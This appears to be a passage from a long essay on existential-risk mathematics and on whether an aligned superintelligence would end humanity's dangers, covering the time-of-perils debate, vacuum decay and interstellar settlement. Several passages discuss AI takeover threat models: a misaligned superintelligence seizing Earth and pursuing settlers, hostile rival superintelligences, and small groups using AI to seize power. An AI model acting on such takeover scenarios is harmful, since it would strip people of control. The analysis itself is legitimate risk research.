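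Eliminating most dangers can still leave humanity with little chance of long-term survival. Suppose humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a risk of 0.1 percent per century. Together they come to about 1 percent per century, which makes surviving for a million years practically impossible. If a superintelligence eliminated nine of them completely, the chance would still be only 1 in 22,000. Ord estimates the total natural risk, from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 for the next century. Even if that stayed constant and there were no other dangers, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

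### Constant and falling risk

Any constant risk, however small, eventually ends in catastrophe, because the chance of surviving *n* centuries at a risk of *r* per century is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have a 99 percent chance of surviving a million years but only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion.

A risk that keeps falling need not end this way. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is

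0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk in each century is below 100 percent, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the risks add up to 20 percent. The chance of a catastrophe can't exceed that sum, so the chance of survival is at least 80 percent.

The risk also has to fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If it is 10 percent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the summed risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that humanity would still have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, and a 19 percent chance of lasting a billion. Since usable resources will run out eventually, what matters in practice is the total risk before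 then, and a slow decline could be nearly as good as a fast one.

### What surviving superintelligence would be worth

The same arithmetic affects how much it matters to get superintelligence right. Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of this, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, the risk is *r* in every century, and a catastrophe means extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

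*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

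(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

In this model, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth as much as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, and even eliminating it adds only the value of one century. If the model were right, surviving superintelligence would matter no more than surviving any other dangerous century.

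Assuming that later centuries are better doesn't change this result much as long as the risk stays high. In a revised version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that each century's value grows with the square of its number, so the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first. At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction, the figure is 60.5. These gains are useful but far smaller than the astronomical ones people often claim for reducing existential risk.

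The picture changes completely if the risk is high now and will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, borrowing a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If *N* dangerous centuries with risk *r* come first, and the risk is *q* in every century after that, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

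The first part covers the dangerous period and is never worth more than one century. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. If the risk is 20 percent for one century and one in a million per century afterwards, eliminating the first century's risk is worth about 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,000 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every century, eliminating it in the first would be worth one century.

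The value of reducing this century's risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterward. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk in the dangerous period is 20 percent. The first two rows are Thorstad's figures, and the third follows from the same formula.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
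|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 16,000 | 2,684 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

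Superintelligence could still be extremely important without being the last challenge. *How bad would human extinction be?*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposes that humanity may face several "great filters", or periods of unusually high risk. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in the first of five consecutive centuries that each carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that the risk then falls to one in a million per century. Removing the first risk would add about 82,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival. But those who survived superintelligence would have only a 41 percent chance of getting through the other four filters, so Bostrom's sentence would be badly wrong.

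### Reasons to expect safety without AI

People who think existential risk is high usually blame technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad points out that, by this reasoning, the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to collapse within a few centuries has to explain why, and he considers three explanations.

One is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought that people had gained power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will grow up as individuals do, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* examines how much safety these virtues would bring. If a government that now acts for 5 percent of the world's population acted for everyone, it might have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but the risk has to fall by a factor of many thousands. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make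 governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. The calculation about unity seems to miss its main benefit, which is that a united humanity would not fight itself or race to build weapons. Still, nobody has explained how humanity would become united within a century or two.

The economic explanation is more precise. In a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, some people produce goods for consumption and others produce safety. The risk at any time is

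*d* × *C*^*a* × *H*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the output of consumption goods, *H* is the output of safety, and *d*, *a* and *b* are positive constants. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore shift workers and scientists from consumption to safety. The risk may rise for some centuries, but under certain conditions it then falls exponentially, which is fast enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite. Economists have suggested that pollution follows a similar path, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once they are rich.

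Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and safety grows by 3 percent. The risk falls by about 62 percent every century. If it is 10 percent in the first century, humanity has about an 85 percent chance of surviving forever. If safety grows no faster than consumption, the risk does not fall, and humanity is certain to go extinct eventually.

Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the largest dangers. Consumption drives climate change, whereas engineered pandemics and misaligned AI come from new technology. The model's results concern what the economy produces, so they need not hold for the technology used to produce it, especially since both sectors depend on technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because someone could use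 the method to aim one at the Earth. The model also describes what a society *should* spend on safety. Real countries may spend less, because they would rather let others pay and their politicians face elections every few years. These objections don't refute the basic mechanism, since richer societies do tend to pay more for safety. But the outcome depends on the model's exponents, which nobody has measured for existential risk.

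The remaining explanation is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad accepts that this would protect humanity from natural disasters, but these make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, since even a message would take years to reach them, but people probably won't build them for many millennia, which makes the dangerous period far too long.

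Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a misaligned AI or a hostile ideology can spread by radio only if somebody is listening. Some groups would move to other planets to get away from Earth, and might cut off contact for fear of such dangers. Only a few of them would have to survive. One commenter answered that a machine able to kill everyone on Earth could send a probe, since spacecraft already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought it would need strange motives to pursue such isolated settlers, but the commenter noted that a system trying to use all available matter for computing would have a reason to go there. Another commenter pointed out that colonies would be fragile because they could not survive without advanced technology. A large number of independent settlements could also create new dangers. Settlement may well help in the long run,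 but it seems unlikely to bring the risk down within the few centuries of the time of perils.

### The argument that Thorstad set aside

These arguments leave out the reason many people find most convincing, which is that AI could end the time of perils. In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could do this by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside as too complicated to address in one paper. In an online discussion of his argument, Thorstad said he was leaving the question open and that the case for the time of perils hypothesis might turn out to depend heavily on views about AI. If he is right about wisdom, growth and space, superintelligence is the main remaining support for the hypothesis.

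In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) later attacked part of that support by arguing against the rapid intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI takes seven and a half months to double its intelligence, but just before the end of month 18 it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and its intelligence then grows toward infinity. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than anyone has given. Fast growth often slows down. In 1960, for example, researchers extended the trend in world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026.

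He also argues that good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, but chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept putting more people and money into the research.

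The example of chips supports both sides. Research got harder, but progress continued because the effort grew to match. AI systems already play a large part in building their successors, and those that do research could increase the effort enormously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to several philosophers who share Thorstad's doubts, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do.

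More importantly, the time of perils hypothesis can hold without an intelligence explosion, provided that superintelligence arrives within a few centuries and makes the world very safe when it does. If superintelligence took two centuries of gradual progress instead of two years, humanity would face the other risks for longer, but as the table indicates, reducing this century's risk could still be immensely valuable. Thorstad's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that the dangerous period will end soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence could end it.

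### Unlikely or negligible?

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a sequel to the post about space, Rendall objects to treating superintelligence as a risk that recurs every century. Background risk, such as the chance of nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. Transition risk is danger that people face once, while going through a change. Creating superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. It may kill everyone, but if it doesn't, much of the danger is over, and if superintelligence can't be built, the danger never existed.

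Rendall also points out that nobody knows the risk, and that this uncertainty raises the chance of a long future. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which gives a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the assumed risk is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long is 37 percent. Someone who finds both risk figures equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 percent. Averaging the two risks first would wrongly give 0.4 percent. The chance of a long future depends mostly on the chance that the risk is very low, which a high average risk doesn't rule out. Rendall gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something, perhaps a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over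 its rivals, will secure humanity's long-term survival. He admits that this is only his judgement.

Thorstad (2023) had already criticised this sort of optimism in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction go wrong by using the total risk over a very long time instead of the risk per period, by ignoring other dangers, and by neglecting how populations grow and shrink. The first mistake hides how low the risk must be for the estimates to hold. Suppose that an action raises humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years by just one in a hundred million. The chance after the action must then be at least one in a hundred million, so the risk per century must be below two in a million if it is constant. According to a summary of the paper, this is about a hundred thousand times lower than many people believe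 the risk per century to be now.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that advanced AI might remove almost all risk of extinction for billions of years. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that such safety is possible, and only a 10 percent chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, preventing a catastrophe now loses 99 percent of its value, which is a small loss if the future could contain 10^52 happy people, one of Bostrom's estimates. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell similarly argued that it isn't enough to show that the time of perils is improbable. With a 1 percent chance that the later risk is one in a million per century, removing a 20 percent risk this century still adds about 2,000 centuries of expected survival.

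Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, says that people can't rescue a claim by giving it a 1 percent chance without new evidence, a move he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". The hypothesis contains four claims: the risk is now 10 or 20 percent per century; it will fall within a few centuries; it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude; and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years. He compares it with a "time of carols" in which all future people have to listen to Christmas carols forever. One can invent endless claims like this, and since they contradict each other, most of them must be extremely improbable.

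Thorstad is right that a claim this specific needs an argument. But the comparison with carols is unfair, as one commenter noted, because nearly everybody wants to survive and will keep trying to, and there is no such effort to make carols eternal. If superintelligence is what lowers the risk, the four claims also support one another, because a system powerful enough to cut the risk ten-thousandfold would have a better than usual chance of keeping it low. Chappell objected that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to establish any particular probability.

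Much of this dispute matters more for deciding what to spend money on than for assessing Bostrom's sentence. A 1 percent chance of lasting safety may be enough to make superintelligence the most important problem in the world, but it is far too low to justify calling superintelligence "probably" the last one.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence could bring the risk low enough

An aligned superintelligence is the best candidate anyone has proposed for lowering the risk that far. It could arrive soon enough, and it would affect nearly every danger at once, including natural ones too large to ignore over a million years. It would also speed up the developments that lead Shulman to expect a low risk, such as cheap protection from disease and settlements in space.

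*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a Rethink Priorities report, lists 18 assumptions that a strong version of this argument may need. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.00038 percent. Bernard warns against taking this number seriously, since the assumptions are connected and some may be unnecessary. Several of the assumptions concern whether the future would be good, for example whether animals would suffer in it, and are irrelevant to whether humanity would survive.

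Five of them do concern how far an aligned AI would reduce the risk. The AI must be able to deal with the other existential dangers, stop any misaligned AI built later, stay aligned indefinitely, never come under the control of anyone with bad intentions, and never be caught unprepared by an unknown danger. If these conditions are independent, each needs a probability of about 87 percent for it to be more likely than not that all five hold. They are probably not independent, because a system that can deal with known dangers is also better placed to notice unknown ones. But a capable system will not necessarily stay aligned or stay out of the wrong hands.

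A risk of one in a million per century is not absurdly low by engineering standards. If a catastrophe can happen only when three independent safeguards fail in the same century, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in that time, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A superintelligence could build many such safeguards and keep adding more to lower the risk further. But safeguards with the same designer could share a flaw. If that flaw had a one in a million chance each year of making them all fail together, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times too high.

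An aligned superintelligence could therefore reduce existential risk enough, and nothing else seems able to do so in time. But the argument that it would do so relies mostly on how capable it would be, and whether risk falls far enough depends just as much on how rarely it would fail. Lasting safety is therefore a serious possibility, but the argument doesn't show that it is probable.

Experience would provide little evidence that the risk had fallen far enough. Ten centuries without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a constant risk above about 26 percent per century. Ruling out a constant risk above one in a million per century with the same confidence would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe. People would have to rely on an analysis of every way the safeguards could fail, and the superintelligence that built them might be the only one able to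 do it.

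## Dangers that could outlast an aligned superintelligence

Suppose that superintelligence serves everyone and makes the Earth about as safe as a planet can be, and that people begin to settle other star systems. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that this settlement would make humanity less safe in the long run. Most people would expect it to make humanity safer, because people elsewhere could rebuild after a disaster in one place.

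Stone, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, sorts disasters by how far they reach. A supereruption or a nuclear war ruins one planet. An exploding star can sterilise several neighbouring systems but not a whole galaxy. A few disasters would spread by themselves and eventually reach everybody, wherever they started. Extra settlements don't protect against these disasters, and each settlement is another place where somebody could start one.

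### What could spread through a galaxy

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that mines asteroids for material, builds copies of itself and sends them to other stars. Somebody could program one to destroy every civilisation it finds. If the number of probes doubled with each generation, there would be more than 100 billion after 37 generations, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way.

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance made of loose quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. It might be more stable than ordinary matter, in which case a droplet could convert whatever it touched and throw off more droplets. Colliding neutron stars may produce it, and a very advanced civilisation might too. (Neutron stars have been colliding for billions of years and the galaxy is still here, which is some reassurance.)

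Stone guesses how likely each danger is to be physically possible, and how likely it would be to end a galaxy-spanning civilisation. These are his figures for the main dangers.

| Danger | Possible | Fatal if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| Strange matter | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Vacuum decay | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100 percent | 80 percent |
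| Conflict with aliens | 75 percent | 90 percent |

He gives another five a 10 percent chance each of being possible: the decay of the particles that make up matter, time travel, changes to the constants of nature, interference from other universes, and the collapse of society or its values. (If our universe is a simulation, whoever runs it could also switch it off, and nobody inside could do much to stop it.) If all ten are independent, his figures imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one is both possible and fatal. But he says the figures are guesses, and a few entries account for most of the total.

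### Vacuum decay

Physicists define the vacuum as the lowest-energy state that the fields filling space can settle into. One of these fields, the Higgs field, gives many particles their mass. Its present state may be only a local low point, like a ball resting in a valley with a much deeper valley beyond the ridge. If the field crossed the ridge anywhere, a bubble of the lower-energy state would form there.

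*Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could do this deliberately, compares it to a bubble in a fizzy drink. Making the bubble's surface costs energy, while filling its volume releases energy. If each unit of surface costs *σ* and each unit of volume releases *ε*, a bubble of radius *R* has the energy

4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*.

The volume grows faster than the surface, so beyond a radius of 2*σ*/*ε*, expansion releases more energy than the growing surface requires. Smaller bubbles shrink, while larger ones grow at almost the speed of light and so arrive with practically no warning. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside, and a calculation from 1980 indicates that the interior would probably collapse. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* points out that most other cosmic disasters leave gas and dust that could form new planets,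 but this one would not.

Whether our vacuum can decay depends partly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below about 171.5 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), give or take 0.4. Some measurements are within about one standard deviation of the limit, and another is 2.6 standard deviations above it. This assumes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, still holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Even if the vacuum is unstable, it should last much longer than the universe has existed, so the worry is that somebody might set off the decay.

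Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that starting the decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field. On current best estimates, their total energy would be only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by a metre, but that energy would have to fit into a region billions of times smaller than a proton. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce so many bosons in the right arrangement, however high the energy, so cosmic rays don't pose this danger. Strumia speculates, however, about future machines that might produce such an arrangement.

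Experts disagree about whether our vacuum can decay and whether technology could trigger the decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 physicists, of whom 20 replied. On average they put the chance that our vacuum can decay at 45.6 percent, though six said 50 percent, often meaning that nobody could know. If decay is possible, 11 saw no chance that even unlimited technology could trigger it. Several argued that natural events would already have triggered it, either in the hot early universe or since. Five put the chance at 90 percent or more, reasoning that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper gives an average of 18.8 percent, although the answers it describes would average at least 25 percent. Multiplying either figure by 45.6 percent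 gives roughly a one in ten chance that somebody could ever trigger vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe* puts that chance at about one in four, mostly because of possible instabilities in a future theory of quantum gravity.

Stone's 50 percent is therefore too high for a danger that settlers might cause. Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, pointed out in the comments on the post that the figure is only the estimated chance that decay is possible in principle. Stone replied that arbitrarily advanced technology can bring about anything physics permits. Finnveden disagreed, noting that physics also permits a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

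### A billion chances a century

Suppose that people have settled a billion star systems, and that each has a one in a trillion chance per century of setting off a disaster that destroys them all. Together they run a risk of

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.1 percent per century.

At that rate, humanity would almost certainly not last a million years. Each system would have to be a thousand times safer still to bring the total risk down to one in a million per century.

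Ord replied to Stone that he had long wanted all settlements to share a constitution that forbids them to attack each other. He had not noticed that even if every settlement keeps to it, the risk of accidents still grows with their number. He offered a simple model in which each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can resettle any planet that is lost. With a small number *n* of planets, the risk to humanity per century is about

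0.1^*n* + *n*/1,000,000.

The risk is 10 percent with one planet and 1 percent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about 7 in a million, then rises again, reaching 63 percent with a million planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but they show how a few settlements could make humanity much safer and a great many could make it much less safe.

Stone concludes that a disaster is practically inevitable, but this follows only if the systems are independent and their chances of disaster never fall. Suppose instead that they all run on copies of one AI, and its design has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw that leads to disaster within the first century. Without the flaw, nothing ever goes wrong. The risk in the first century is still 0.1 percent, but humanity now has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a million years.

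Uncertainty about physics has a similar effect. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, a billion settlements are no more likely to do so than one. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody can, the chance that settlers cause it can't exceed 10 percent, however many of them there are. The commenter MichaelStJules compared this to tossing a coin that may have heads on both sides. The more often it lands heads, the more confident one should be that tails is impossible. Stone answered that a galactic civilisation would need to know whether its coin always lands heads or does so only 99.9999999 percent of the time, and he could not see how it would find out.

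The chances could also fall as people learn more. If each system's chance fell by 1 percent every century, the risks from a billion systems would add up to only about 10 percent over all time. New settlements would raise the total, and Ord thinks it would be very hard to compensate for billions of them within a few centuries. But reaching even a billion stars would take thousands of years at nearly the speed of light, since only about two million lie within 500 light-years of the Earth.

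### A rival superintelligence

Stone also worries about a second superintelligence with different aims, built in a distant system. He argues that destruction is easier than defence, since countries that took centuries to build could be gone within an hour of a nuclear attack. A superintelligence that didn't care about its own survival, perhaps because its makers wanted it to end all suffering in the galaxy, could even use a weapon that would destroy it too.

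Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely that attackers would have the advantage in space. To destroy something far away, they have to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the target can keep moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years away sees where a space habitat was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to get there. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second during those twenty years, it could be 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. A planet could not dodge like this, because its orbit is easy to predict. Still, in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), a follow-up to his first post, Stone writes that he now thinks defence probably has the advantage.

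If so, hostile probes and conquering superintelligences are much less dangerous than his table implies. MacAskill expects whole star systems to be easy to defend, which would also make these threats less dangerous. But no defence can stop vacuum decay, and another commenter, Aviel Parrack, observed that if nobody can conquer a distant civilisation, nobody can stop it from committing atrocities. Nobody could stop it from running a dangerous experiment either.

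An aligned superintelligence would therefore do best to act before the settlers leave. One suggestion in the discussion was to send AI monitors with them to enforce the law. This works only if superintelligence comes before settlement, which seems likely. Stone cites a median forecast of 2248 for the first crewed interstellar mission and adds that later, faster ships could probably overtake an early one.

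### Aliens and the limits of physics

Finnveden and his co-authors concede in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that even a perfectly stable institution could not last forever. It might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, and it will eventually run out of usable resources. A physical event such as a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears everything apart, might also destroy the universe, though they know of no such event in standard cosmology.

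Running out of resources hardly counts as an existential catastrophe, because a civilisation that has made good use of everything within reach has fulfilled its potential. Aliens are a more serious problem, since nobody on Earth can align them or set rules for them in advance. Stone argues that if they exist, humanity has no long-term future, because one of their civilisations will eventually set off something like vacuum decay. The expanding bubble from such an event could already be travelling towards Earth.

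Joseph Chu replied that other civilisations have had billions of years to do this and we are still here. Perhaps we are alone in this region, or Stone overrates the dangers, or the aliens are careful. Stone answered that if a bubble had reached us, nobody would be here to notice. Our survival is therefore only weak evidence that we are safe, though Stone's point gives no reason to think that bubbles exist. The best models known to Finnveden and colleagues suggest that humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years. An aligned superintelligence could still keep humanity safe for a million years, which is the modest reading of "for good".

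Distance might protect some people even from vacuum decay. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could catch them all. Dan Keys corrected the physics. If two probes leave at speeds *u* and *v*, and *c* is the speed of light, each sees the other recede at

(*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²).

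Two probes that travel in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light separate at only 94 percent of it, as measured from either probe. If space were not expanding, a bubble growing at the speed of light would catch every ship eventually. A ship travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light with a 1,000-year head start would last 100,000 years from its launch.

Because space is expanding, some settlers could escape for good. In the *Destroying the universe* model, galaxies at the frontier survive if settlement spreads fast enough compared with how long each newly settled galaxy takes to trigger a decay. If it spreads too slowly, almost nothing survives. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut off our small group of galaxies from all others, so a disaster elsewhere could no longer reach it. Complete extinction may therefore be avoidable, but losing everything except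 a thin shell of distant settlements would still be an existential catastrophe because it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

### Governing the settlers

Stone thinks that only a very powerful government could prevent such disasters in a galaxy full of settlers. He sets six requirements.

1. It spreads at least as fast as the settlers do.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate or avoid it.
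3. It knows every possible route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can find new alien civilisations and either work with them or extend its rule to them.

He says that a government with this much knowledge and power would basically be God, and that people might need at least a superintelligence before they travel to other stars. He would ban interstellar travel until people work out how to govern it.

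No central government could enforce a ban on such experiments across the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and news of a forbidden experiment would arrive at about the same time as the bubble it created. Each star system would need its own guardian that could act without waiting for instructions. Finnveden and colleagues think that widely separated copies of an institution could keep the same values and settle any differences by a procedure fixed in advance, although they would also share any flaw in the original.

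Stone's follow-up looks for less drastic solutions. He takes the phrase "vulnerable universe" from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, and it echoes Bostrom's "vulnerable world". Stone's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation now varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. He argues that they become practically inevitable only when the galaxy contains many actors that are powerful and have different values, so changing one of these conditions would be enough.

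One way to limit power is to cap the resources any civilisation may own. A single strong enforcer could uphold the cap, or neighbours could agree to act together against anyone who exceeds it. But an enforcer could become corrupt, and several civilisations could secretly pool their resources. A cap on energy would also have to be very low if 500 joules in the right place were enough to start vacuum decay. However, the machine needed to put them there would probably be enormous and hard to hide.

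Differences in values might disappear without enforcement if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything. Nobody knows whether they would. People could instead keep the number of actors small by sending only machines to harvest energy from distant systems, or by living in virtual worlds where they can't affect anything outside. Some of these futures sound attractive, and none requires watching a billion independent governments. Stone doesn't choose between them. He expects any plan made today to be bad, and thinks an aligned superintelligence would replace it.

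The simplest plan is to wait. Complex life on Earth has perhaps another one or two billion years before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, so even 10,000 years of study would use very little of that time. The main argument against a long delay is that aliens might settle the galaxy first and leave humanity no say in how to govern it.

### Whose challenge would it be?

In Stone's table, the chance that at least one of the dangers is possible and fatal is 99.6 percent. Taking the replies into account lowers it to 48 percent. This assumes that defence beats attack, so that probes, rival superintelligences and aliens are no longer fatal. It also leaves out social collapse, which needn't spread from one place to everywhere else, and lowers the estimate for vacuum decay to 10 percent. Stone says that a conservative estimate for the more speculative physics would be closer to 1 percent per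 item, which brings the total down to 14 percent. In most cases somebody would still have to set the disaster off. However, he thinks he has listed fewer than half of the dangers that exist, and a superintelligence might discover many more.

These dangers are therefore a good reason to doubt that an aligned superintelligence would make humanity safe for good, but they don't make that outcome improbable. They count most against reading Bostrom's sentence to mean that no serious danger would remain, because a civilisation that has to guard against vacuum decay for billions of years still faces one. His sentence is more plausible if it means only that humans would no longer deal with the dangers themselves. Machines would do the work of guarding a galaxy, and the successors who depended on them might not be biologically human.

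People might have to decide soon after superintelligence arrives whether to settle the galaxy, and under what rules. A mistake could be permanent, because nobody can reliably call back settlers who have spread across thousands of light-years. If humans make the decision themselves, they face at least one more existential challenge after superintelligence, though with far better advice than they have ever had. If they leave it to the superintelligence, Bostrom's sentence holds, but they will have given up one of the most important decisions about their own future.

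## Outcomes between losing control and full success

People may have to make several decisions, including whether to settle the galaxy, before a superintelligence can help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is mainly about such decisions. In it, they imagine a sceptic who concludes from the two-case argument that everything except alignment can wait.

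MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a number of "grand challenges" can't wait, including new weapons, seizures of power, the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, the ownership of resources in space, and the effect of AI on what people believe. They count a challenge as grand if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible outcome. This threshold is low enough to include a technology that let a totalitarian regime keep 1 percent of all resources forever, which would not be an existential catastrophe. A civilisation could therefore face many grand challenges without facing an existential risk, so the length of the list is not evidence against Bostrom's view.

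MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, so the challenges would come quickly, while people would still think at their usual speed. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the negotiators would have chosen a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

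### Why some problems can't wait

Some challenges will arrive before the superintelligence that could handle them. AI may become able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone has AI that can reliably counter them. A small group could also use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI can overthrow a government more easily with the help of powerful people than without it. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the old balance of power if that group controlled it.

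In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Countries are now setting the first norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how many drones they build once AI makes huge drone armies possible. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without producing a treaty. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules, but they still disagree about whether to make them legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted.

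This may be the best chance to set a precedent while these armies are still small. But a weak text would set the precedent that the strongest military powers can keep their options open. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for starting early because treaties and institutions take years to build, as the long delay illustrates. A superintelligence could draft better rules quickly, but it would find it harder to persuade reluctant governments to accept them. Choosing leaders early matters too, because terms of office usually last for years, so whoever holds power when AI starts to improve very quickly will probably hold it throughout the most important period.

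Rules for outer space may last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

### A sure fifth or a one in five chance of everything

Agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it is the first to succeed. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them.

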